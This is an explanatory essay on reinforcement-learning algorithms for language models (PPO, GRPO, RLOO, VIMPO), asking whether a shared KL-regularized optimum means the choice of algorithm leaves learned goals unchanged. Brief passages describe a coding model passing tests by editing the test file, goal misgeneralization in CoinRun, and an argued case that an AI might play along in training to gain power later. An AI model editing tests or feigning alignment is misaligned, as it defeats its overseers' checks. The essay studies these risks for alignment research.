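# Whether the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm affects learned goals when the optima coincide

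## Training with and without a critic, and the argument from a shared optimum

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scorer rates the result, and an optimizer adjusts the system to make actions like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI developers apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after a much longer phase in which the model gains its knowledge and fluency by learning to predict text. Reinforcement learning then changes which of the many possible responses the model tends to write.

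Several algorithms can do this job. Some train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come from any given point in a response. Others have no critic and compare each response's reward with the rewards of other responses. The best-known algorithm with a critic is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and the best-known without one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning.

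Training with a critic and training without one can both work towards the same objective, which is high reward without drifting far from the starting model. If two algorithms have the same best solution, the argument goes, the choice between them affects memory, stability and cost but not what the finished model ends up pursuing. If this is right, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, can ignore the critic and study only the rewards and the training data.

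### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a rule for choosing the next action a policy, or an actor when it is trained with a critic. Here the action is the next token, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far.

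Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop. The policy writes a complete response to a prompt, and a scorer assigns the response a number. The scorer may be a reward model, which is another network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer, or a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. A frozen copy of the policy from before this phase, called the reference model, computes the probability of the same text, and the gap between its probability and the policy's becomes a penalty. The optimizer then slightly adjusts the policy's weights, and the loop repeats with new prompts, often for thousands or millions of batches.

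Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write the objective of this loop as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, r is its reward, and θ is the policy's weights. π is the probability that the policy or the reference model gives to the response, depending on the subscript. The logarithm, averaged over responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The whole expression is called a KL-regularized objective. The number β sets how strongly it penalizes departures from the reference model. Below, R is the reward minus this penalty.

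An optimizer needs to know which small change in θ would raise J. The difficulty is that a random draw sits between the weights and the reward, and nobody can differentiate through the draw. A fact from elementary calculus gets around it: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. With that substitution the gradient becomes an average over responses that the policy itself samples, and training can estimate it from a batch:

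$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The factor with the logarithm is the direction in weight space that makes token a_t more likely in state s_t. The update makes the token more likely when the number A_t is positive and less likely when it is negative, and the size of A_t sets the strength of the update. All four algorithms below have this form and differ mainly in what they use for A_t.

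### Subtracting a baseline

The simplest choice for A_t is the reward itself. This gives the right update on average, but it works badly in practice because individual updates are noisy. Suppose a reward model gives one response 10 and another 11. With raw rewards, the update pushes both up almost equally hard, and the noise from which responses happened to be sampled obscures the small difference between them. Subtracting a reference level of 10.5 first makes the update push the first response down and the second up. This reference level is called a baseline, and the reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better the output did than expected.

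One might worry that a badly chosen baseline would steer training somewhere else. On average it cannot, provided that it depends only on the state s and not on the action a that the sampler drew. The proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]&=b(s)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\\&=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\\&=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.\end{aligned}$$

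Probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the baseline contributes nothing to the expected gradient. This holds whether the baseline comes from a running average, other responses or a neural network with billions of parameters, and even if it is very inaccurate. The baseline only changes how much the gradient estimates vary.

The claim that a critic is harmless relies heavily on this identity, which requires that the baseline not depend on the sampled action and that the samples come from the current policy. Large training systems seldom meet the sampling condition exactly, because one set of machines generates responses while another is already updating the weights. Lambert concedes that recent results with language models all fall slightly outside the theory for this reason.

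### Four advantages for the same four responses

REINFORCE (1992) is the simplest method. It takes the reward for the whole response and subtracts a simple baseline, for which Ahmadian and colleagues use the average of all rewards so far in training. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. GRPO also samples a group, but it subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. PPO gets its baseline from the critic.

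This example uses one prompt and four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, as a checker of mathematical answers might assign. The running average for REINFORCE is 0.3, PPO's critic predicts 0.4 from the prompt, and the example omits the KL penalty. In the table, G is the number of responses, a bar marks the group mean, σ is the standard deviation and V is the critic's prediction.

| Method | Advantage of response i | Responses with reward 1 | Responses with reward 0 |
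|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $R_i-b_{\text{running}}$ | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| RLOO | $R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$ | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| GRPO | $(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma_r$ | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| PPO (λ = 1) | $R_i-V(s_{i,t})$ | +0.60 | −0.40 |

For RLOO, the other responses in a correct response's group have rewards 0, 0 and 1, and subtracting their mean of one third from the correct response's reward of 1 leaves two thirds. For GRPO, the group mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct response gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. (Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives 0.87 instead.) The PPO row holds only for the first token, where the critic's input is just the prompt. At later tokens, the input also includes the response so far, so the critic's prediction changes.

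All four methods agree on the signs and differ on the sizes. The PPO figures add up to +0.4 over the four responses, because the critic predicted 0.4 and the group averaged 0.5. This batch therefore pushes all four responses up slightly more than it should, but by the identity above, the excess averages out over many batches. The methods also differ when every response in a group earns the same reward. RLOO and GRPO then assign zero to all of them and the weights do not change, whereas PPO with a critic still predicting 0.4 would assign +0.6 to each of four correct answers and push them all up.

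In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) compare the formulas of PPO, RLOO and GRPO and mark which give an unbiased gradient, meaning one that is right on average. PPO's is unbiased in the form shown here, and so is RLOO's, because the leave-one-out average never contains the reward of the response being scored. GRPO's is biased. Including a response's own reward in the mean would be harmless by itself, since it only multiplies every advantage by (G − 1)/G. This amounts to a slightly smaller step, and multiplying 0.5 by 4/3 gives back RLOO's 0.67. But GRPO also divides by σ, which varies from group to group and depends on the same rewards. The division can change where training settles, which is a reason to doubt that GRPO shares the optimum at all.

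PPO and GRPO also both use clipping. Both reuse a batch for several updates, and to prevent destructive jumps, they stop pushing a token once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction since sampling. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in their language-model runs and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning, so it is unlikely to explain differences between the two algorithms.

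The algorithms still differ in how finely they assign credit. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO compute one number per response and apply it to every token, so if a correct solution contains a mistake that the model later repaired, the mistake is reinforced as much as the repair. PPO's critic is usually another copy of the language model that outputs a single number at each token. It is trained to predict the reward that later arrives, so each token can have its own advantage.

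### The dial between observed reward and prediction

So far the critic has served only as a baseline. PPO usually gives it a larger role through generalized advantage estimation, in which a number λ between 0 and 1 sets the size of that role.

The building block is the change in the critic's forecast across one token, plus any reward that arrives there:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

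The general formula also discounts later rewards, but developers of language models normally turn discounting off because the reward is for the response as a whole. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed reward minus the critic's prediction at token t. At λ = 0, the estimate is the critic's prediction at the next token minus its prediction at token t, so the observed reward enters only at the last token. Using the critic's later predictions in place of part of the observed reward is called bootstrapping.

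For example, a critic might predict 0.4 before the first token of a three-token response, 0.7 after it and 0.2 after the second, and the finished response might earn 0. The three changes are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.2. With λ = 1, the first token has an advantage of −0.4, so the update penalizes it for the response's failure. With λ = 0, its advantage is +0.3, and the update makes it more likely. With λ = 0.5, the terms cancel and the token contributes nothing to the update. Lambert's *Lecture 3*, from the course that accompanies his book, gives 0.95 as a typical default for language models, which makes the advantage −0.36.

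Which answer is right depends on the critic's accuracy. If the opening was good and the second token spoiled it, +0.3 is fair credit for the opening, and the −0.4 given to every token is noise that would average out only over many more samples. If the critic overrates openings of that kind, bootstrapping rewards the policy for matching the critic's mistake. The baseline identity does not rule out this bias, because it requires a number that does not depend on the sampled action, and the forecast after a token depends on that token. Only a critic with perfectly accurate forecasts would leave the expected gradient unchanged.

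A λ close to 1 can still mean heavy bootstrapping when responses are long. For the first of 1,000 tokens, λ = 0.95 gives the full observed outcome a weight of 0.95 to the power 999, or about 6 in 10²³. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a rule from earlier work, λ = 1 − 1/(αH), where H is the length of the response. The observed outcome then keeps a minimum weight that hardly depends on length. This minimum is about 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5, but only 0.000045 for α = 0.1. "PPO" thus covers both methods in which the critic does almost nothing but reduce noise and methods in which the early tokens of a response are trained almost entirely on the critic's estimates.

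Ahmadian and colleagues tried four settings of λ (1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0) on a 7-billion-parameter model, using a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each reduction in λ lowered the reward reached in training. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the critic removes too little noise to make up for the errors it introduces. But they didn't measure goals, and a model can end training with a lower reward without having learned a different goal.

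### What a learned goal is

Nobody can identify a neural network's goals by inspecting its internals, so the workable definition is based on behaviour. A model's learned goal is the outcome it steers towards when outcomes that occurred together in training no longer do.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" produced the same moves and the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. By the behavioural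 definition, its learned goal was the end of the level, although every reward in training had been for reaching the coin.

Their formal version compares two explanations of a policy's behaviour at test time. One treats the policy as a device, a fixed rule that follows no aim. The other treats it as an agent maximizing some reward function, not necessarily the one from training. When the agent explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable but the true reward is low, they call it goal misgeneralization. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate reward function given the behaviour. How well this distinguishes the candidates depends on the tests. For CoinRun, "move right" and "move towards a tall wall that faces left" both fit the basic result, so they needed further experiments to favour "move right".

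Small changes in the training data had large effects on the learned goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it in new positions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper that replicated the experiment, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Neither result shows whether the choice of algorithm affects the learned goal. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO throughout, so their comparison changed the levels but not the algorithm.

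The same split can occur in a language model that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests. If the tests are thorough, working code passes and broken code fails, so trying to pass the tests and trying to make the program work lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour when the model encounters a faulty test or a test file it has permission to edit.

### The argument in three premises

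The case for treating the choice of algorithm as irrelevant to goals can now be put exactly.

1. The algorithms share one optimum: the same policy maximizes the objective that each of them climbs.
2. Training reaches that optimum, or comes close enough that the remaining distance does not matter.
3. Behaviour at the optimum fixes the learned goal.

Therefore the choice of algorithm makes no difference to the learned goal.

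Lambert supports premise 1 at the end of his lecture, where he writes that "All methods optimize the same policy gradient objective." He adds that the algorithm mostly determines stability, efficiency and engineering burden, while the quality of the data and of the reward signal matters more. He draws no conclusion about goals. Wei and colleagues also treat PPO and GRPO as two estimators of one gradient, but their experiments gave both methods the same policy objective and varied how each computes its advantages. In their usual forms, the two algorithms are not guaranteed to share an objective. They differ in GRPO's division by σ and in whether the KL penalty enters through the reward or as a separate term. Many developers who train models to reason drop the penalty, which changes the objective.

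The argument also uses the word "optimum" ambiguously, and it works only if all three premises are true under the same meaning. If the optimum is the best response distribution for every prompt the model could ever receive, premise 3 is almost true by definition, because two models that behave identically everywhere have the same learned goal if behaviour defines goals. But premise 2 then fails, because training samples only some prompts and no training run comes near such an optimum. If the optimum is the best distribution on the training prompts alone, premise 2 becomes believable, but premise 3 becomes a substantial claim that CoinRun seems to refute, since an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants the right-hand end can both be optimal on every level they trained on.

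*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the case against premise 3 in terms of present-day AI. It grants, in a footnote, that there is a unique optimum, but argues that different motivations would still produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that cares about reward for its own sake, one that plays along in order to gain power later, and one with a jumble of habits that happen to score well would all do whatever training selects for, and would differ only in deployment. The argument is theoretical, with no experiment behind it, and the post acknowledges that it leaves out influences such as the AI's own reflection on its aims. It does show that one can accept premises 1 and 2 and still reject the conclusion.

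The next two sections, "The optimum that the KL penalty defines" and "Algorithms that turn out to aim at different optima", test premise 1. "One optimum, different routes to it" covers premise 2, and "Same behaviour in training, different goals outside it" covers premise 3.

Critics could matter even if all three premises held, because the argument above concerns only the policy, and some people consider the critic part of the agent. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that human preferences are largely the output of a critic in the brain, a learned estimate of future reward, and that an AI with a similar design would have its goals in one place where engineers could inspect and edit them. A commenter objected that a person's reward system would rate heroin very highly, yet the person avoids it and does not want it, so the preference must lie in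 the actor's habits. The reply was that the critic still controls the choice whenever someone thinks ahead, because it evaluates each imagined outcome.

That exchange depends on whether the system consults the critic when it chooses an action. In PPO for language models, the policy writes the text without consulting the critic, whose predictions affect only the update that follows. The critic can therefore affect such a model's goals only through its effects on the policy's weights, unless developers build systems that keep the critic and use it to choose actions. "What a critic can leave behind in the trained model" examines those effects, and "Whether a critic is a crux in arguments about AI goals" returns to agents that would consult a critic as they act.

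## The optimum that the KL penalty defines

The first premise requires a single best policy for the algorithms to share. The KL-regularized objective has one, and a few lines of algebra give a formula for it. The formula contains the reward, the reference model and β, but no critic or baseline, which is much of why the shared-optimum argument looks so strong in theory.

### Solving for the best policy

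Training averages the objective over many prompts, but a policy that can treat each prompt independently can maximize it one prompt at a time. For a single prompt x, the task is to choose the probabilities π(y|x) that maximize

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Without the penalty, the best choice would be to put all the probability on the highest-scoring response. With the penalty, the best choice is to multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

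$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big).$$

To check this, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Putting that into J cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

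The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* scores β log Z(x), and every other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) derives the result for decision problems in general, and Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* works through the version for language models.

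The strict concavity of J gives a second proof that the optimum is unique. J is strictly concave because expected reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL penalty is strictly convex in them. A blend of two different policies therefore always scores higher than the average of their scores. If two different policies tied for best, a blend of them would score higher than both, which is impossible.

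Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. On this reading, the prior and the evidence determine the target distribution independently of the method used to approximate it, and reinforcement learning is one of several such methods. This is the most careful version of premise 1.

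### Three answers, two of them rewarded

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A is wrong and gets a reward of 0, B and C are right and get a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. To find the optimum, we multiply the reference probabilities of B and C by exp(1/0.5), about 7.39, and leave A's at 0.7. The resulting weights are 0.7, 1.478 and 0.739, which sum to Z = 2.917. Dividing by Z gives optimal probabilities of 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25. The table compares this optimum with some other policies.

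| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.195 |
| B and C equally | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.369 |
| B and C at 2:1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.398 |
| Optimum π* | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.535 |

The optimal policy still gives the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, because at this β removing the rest of A would add more penalty than reward. With a smaller β of 0.1, A falls to about 0.01%, while B and C settle at two thirds and one third.

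B remains twice as likely as C at either setting, although the reward treats them alike. In Bayesian terms the evidence does not discriminate between them, so the prior odds survive. In general, the odds between two responses at the optimum are the reference odds multiplied by exp of their reward difference over β, and equal rewards make that factor one. (With β at zero the objective no longer chooses between B and C at all, a case for "One optimum, different routes to it".)

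The same arithmetic applies to the coding model from the previous section. Suppose the reference model repairs the program in 20% of attempts, edits the test file in 0.1%, and fails otherwise, and that both repairs and edits pass the tests. At the optimum, repairs still outnumber edits by 200 to 1. With a small β the failures almost disappear, so edits rise from 0.1% of attempts to about 0.5%. Every algorithm that reaches this optimum on this prompt produces the same mixture, whether or not it used a critic.

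Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, regard this inheritance from the reference model as a defect. They want a trained model to match the reward model's own preference distribution, giving each answer with probability proportional to exp(r). In the example, those probabilities are 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. The KL optimum differs from this distribution even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and they prove that in extreme cases a minority preference can shrink towards zero. They propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which moves the optimum to the distribution they want. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the divergence from the reward model's preferences was 2.23 with the KL penalty and 1.57 with a version of their objective adapted to natural text. Both runs used PPO, so the difference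 came from the objective, as the formula implies.

### What uniqueness takes for granted

The objective is strictly concave in the policy's probabilities, but not necessarily in the network weights that the optimizer adjusts. One set of weights answers every prompt, so a change that improves one response distribution can disturb another. Korbak and colleagues note that π* may lie outside the set of distributions that a given network can represent. The best the network can then do is minimize its average divergence from π* over the training prompts. The optimum now depends on the mix of prompts, unlike that of a perfectly flexible policy, and two policies that behave differently can be equally good. Even where the network can represent π*, many settings of the weights may produce it, so the optimum is unique in the policy's outputs but not necessarily in its internal workings.

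The formula also sums over every possible response, while training samples only a few. Suppose the example had a fourth answer, D, with a reference probability of 0.001 (taken from A) and a reward of 5. Its weight is 0.001 × exp(10), about 22, so the optimum gives D a probability of about 88%. But a group of eight responses from the reference model contains D less than 1% of the time. An algorithm could train on this prompt for a long time, settle on what looks like the optimum for A, B and C, and still be far from the true optimum. Whether it finds D depends on how it samples and how quickly it stops sampling unlikely responses, which are properties of the training procedure.

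Finally, the maximization has to be exact. Xiao and colleagues assume this, along with a policy flexible enough to express any distribution. Such assumptions are reasonable for deriving an objective's optimum, but they don't establish how close a real training run gets to it.

### Reading the advantage off the finished policy

Rearranging the formula for π* produces the fact that makes a critic look superfluous:

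$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x).$$

The quantity β log Z(x), called the soft value in reinforcement learning, is the highest score any policy can get on the prompt, counting both reward and penalty. An ideal critic that had learned to include the penalty would predict this value from the prompt. The right-hand side is therefore an advantage, the reward minus a critic's prediction, and the left-hand side can be computed from only two probabilities.

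In the example, the soft value is 0.535. The scaled log-ratio for A is 0.5 × log(0.24/0.7) = −0.535, and the same calculation gives +0.465 for B and C. Adding 0.535 to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 1. An ordinary critic, which predicts reward alone, would give this policy a value of 0.76, so the advantages would be −0.76, +0.24 and +0.24. Subtracting 0.225, which is β times the KL divergence, from each scaled log-ratio gives the same advantages.

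Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, uses the same rearrangement. As Lambert explains, it treats the log-ratio as a reward, so it needs no separate reward model. The unknown Z(x) cancels because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

The identity also holds token by token. Let V(s) be the soft value of a partial response s, defined as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference model might finish it. The probability that π* gives to the next token is the combined weight of all the completions that begin with that token, which works out as the reference probability times exp of the change in V, divided by β. Taking logarithms,

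$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the temporal-difference error δ from generalized advantage estimation, with the soft value in place of PPO's critic. Summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, as the critic's predictions do in PPO at λ = 1. No reward follows the last token, so the final V is zero and the sum is the reward minus V(x), as before.

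To see what the token version adds, suppose each of the three answers is two tokens long. A starts with one token, while B and C share a different first token and diverge at the second. The reference model picks the shared token with probability 0.3 and the optimum picks it with probability 0.76, so its log-ratio times β is +0.465. At the second token, both models choose between B and C at 2:1, so the log-ratio is zero. All the credit goes to the first token because it determines whether the answer is right, and the second token cannot affect the reward. GRPO would instead give both tokens the same advantage.

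### Older versions of the identity

Schulman and colleagues stated the identity in 2017, six years before Direct Preference Optimization came out, while comparing policy-gradient methods with Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action in each state and derives the policy from those estimates. In "soft" Q-learning, which includes the KL penalty, any table of these estimates can be rewritten as a state value plus a log-ratio. Substituting this into Q-learning's squared-error loss splits the gradient into a policy gradient and the gradient of a loss for fitting the state value. Policy-gradient methods and soft Q-learning therefore make the same update on average, provided that the samples come from the current policy.

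This is stronger than the claim that the optima coincide, since it also covers the steps along the way. But it does not show that a policy-gradient method can do without a value estimate, because the equivalent method is an actor-critic and includes the critic's training loss. The equivalence also fixes the weight on that loss. When Schulman and colleagues tested the equivalence on Atari games, the theoretical weight was 100, while practitioners used 0.5, and training with 100 was unstable until the team rescaled the gradients. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q-learning*, from the same year, gives a quicker proof with a similar qualification, that the two methods agree "in expectation, and trained to optimality".

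In *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) proved that, with an entropy bonus instead of a reference model, the telescoped identity holds at the optimum along any sequence of actions, including sequences the policy would rarely choose. They also proved that if a policy and a value function satisfy the identity in every state and for every action, both are optimal. One can therefore train them by reducing the mismatch between the two sides of the identity. They built an algorithm that does this, and a variant in which a single network supplies both the policy and the values, so that the actor is also the critic. On small tasks such as copying or adding strings of digits, the single network did slightly worse than separate networks when the task was easy, and as well or better when it was hard.

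### VIMPO, which trains on the identity

*VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It has no value network and instead gets an implied value at every token from the log-ratio between the policy in training and the frozen reference model.

Each training step begins as in GRPO, with a scored group of responses to one prompt. The group's average reward R̄ stands in for the value of the prompt. For a response with final reward R, the value loss is then

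$$\mathcal{L}_V=\frac12\Big[\sum_t\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t\Big)-\big(R-\bar R\big)\Big]^2,$$

where KL_t is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at step t. The loss pushes the summed log-ratio of each response towards that response's reward relative to its group. If half of a group is correct, the target is +0.5 for the correct responses and −0.5 for the others. The optimizer treats the KL term as a constant, since otherwise it could reduce the loss by manipulating that term instead of aligning log-ratios with rewards.

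A second loss improves the policy with a PPO-style clipped update. The advantage for each token is its β log-ratio minus β KL_t. Reward therefore enters only through the value loss, which has already changed the log-ratios that the policy update uses.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 54,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. VIMPO scored higher than GRPO on all four test sets, averaging 39.5% against 37.4%. It scored 81.6% against 79.6% on MATH-500, and 20.8% against 17.6% on problems from AIME 2025, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. When they flipped a quarter of the training rewards at random, VIMPO scored 35.9% against GRPO's 32.2% after 200 steps. They suggest that VIMPO suffers less from bad labels because its policy update is not directly proportional to each reward. Training on the value loss alone, without that update,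 still improved the model, but more slowly.

These are single runs of one small model in one subject, so the two-point gap could be partly due to chance. Kang and colleagues also didn't compare VIMPO with PPO or any other method that trains a critic, so the results don't show whether the implied value works as well as a learned one. The GRPO baseline ran without a KL penalty, as is common for reasoning models, so the two methods had different objectives.

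VIMPO's own target also differs slightly from π*, because it uses the ordinary value, which counts expected reward but leaves out future KL penalties. This makes no difference for single-token answers, where the subtracted KL term accounts for the whole gap, but it does for longer ones. If C in the two-token example earned 0 instead of 1, the optimum would choose the token that leads to B and C with probability 0.69. VIMPO's condition, solved exactly, gives 0.74, because it ignores the KL penalty for steering from C to B at the next step. Kang and colleagues chose the ordinary value to avoid estimating future penalties. Choi et al. (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, prove that a related method, which gets its values from the policy by normalizing them across a group of responses, recovers the true value function up to a constant.

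### Whether the identity makes the critic redundant

VIMPO is decent evidence that a language model can get token-level credit without a separate value network. The identity does not support the bolder inference that a critic adds nothing, with everything it could have supplied already contained in the finished policy and its reference model. The main reason is that the identity holds only at the optimum.

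At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the implied advantages are zero, whatever the rewards. A critic or a group mean, by contrast, is useful from the first batches. Partway through training, the log-ratios reflect everything the policy has learned so far, including chance changes. Suppose that the three-answer policy has moved from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. The implied soft advantages of B and C are then 0.28 and 0.20, although both answers earn the same reward, because B's probability happened to grow faster. An update based on those numbers alone would widen the gap, and VIMPO needs its value loss to correct it. A trained critic also makes errors, but different ones, which push the policy in different directions during training.

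Real runs also stay far from the point where the identity becomes exact. Kang and colleagues set β to 0.0005. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula multiplies the odds of the right answer by exp(2,000). At that optimum, a policy would almost never miss a training problem that the reference model solves even once in a million attempts. So if a group contains both right and wrong answers to such a problem, the policy that produced it has not reached the optimum.

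Using the identity also requires both models. The trained policy alone gives probabilities of 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25, and we can't tell from these whether B leads C because training favoured it or because the reference model already did. A uniform reference model with rewards that rank B above C would produce the same distribution. Separating the two explanations requires running the reference model on the same text. A deployed model does not consult its reference model as it writes, so it has no built-in critic in the sense of something that evaluates its options while it acts. Researchers with access to both models could use the identity to estimate which tokens training came to favour, and by how much.

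Even a perfect readout would cover only the prompts that training optimized. The formula for π* applies to each prompt separately, so it determines the policy's behaviour on a new prompt only if training also maximized the objective there. On other prompts, the log-ratio depends on how the network generalizes, which is the subject of "Same behaviour in training, different goals outside it".

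## Algorithms that turn out to aim at different optima

The formula for π* gives the policy that any algorithm following the gradient of J moves toward. Several common algorithms follow a slightly different gradient because their designers rescaled a reward, averaged a loss or replaced an observed outcome with a prediction. Some of these seemingly minor numerical changes are harmless, but others give the algorithm a different optimal policy.

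### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. With eight responses and rewards of 1 or 0, this raises a correct response's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65 if it is the only correct one, and from 0.125 to 0.38 if seven of the eight are correct. The division triples the advantages in both cases, but only doubles them in an evenly split group, where the standard deviation is 0.5. Prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right therefore gain weight relative to the rest. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias.

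Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly how dividing by σ, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, changes GRPO's update. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt is σ times the difference between the direction in weight space that makes the correct responses more likely and the direction that makes the incorrect ones more likely. Without the division, the factor is σ². As groups grow, GRPO ends up maximizing 2·arcsin√p instead of the success rate p, a result Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of that function, 1/√(p(1−p)), is the weight GRPO gives to a small improvement on a prompt. It is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and 4.6 when it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time.

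Small groups weaken the effect. With eight responses per group, a prompt at 5% success gets 54% of its large-group weight and a prompt at 50% success gets 93%, so the harder prompt counts about 1.3 times as much as the other instead of 2.3 times. This happens mainly because two thirds of the harder prompt's groups contain no correct response, and a group whose responses are all correct or all wrong doesn't change the model's parameters.

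DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong and draws more prompts to fill the batch. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that this creates a selection effect. A correct response stays in the batch only if another response in its group was wrong, so the responses it is compared with are worse on average than the model's usual ones. At a success rate of 90%, with groups of eight, the surviving correct responses get nearly twice the advantage they should on average, and dividing by σ rescales this error without removing it. But the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update anyway, so discarding them doesn't change the balance between prompts.

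On a single prompt with no KL penalty, the division doesn't move the optimum. Both p and 2·arcsin√p are highest at p = 1, so the best policy under either is to be right every time. The weights matter when the network cannot get everything right and improving on one prompt makes it worse on another. Bay and Yearick calculated from the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that the division raises the share of the total weight on extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. As *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives, the objective without the division is the plain average success rate.

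The difference hardly shows in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic problems for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, and a variant without the division by σ or the length averaging discussed below reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. All the variants were still improving when training stopped, so the experiment gives little evidence of where they would have settled.

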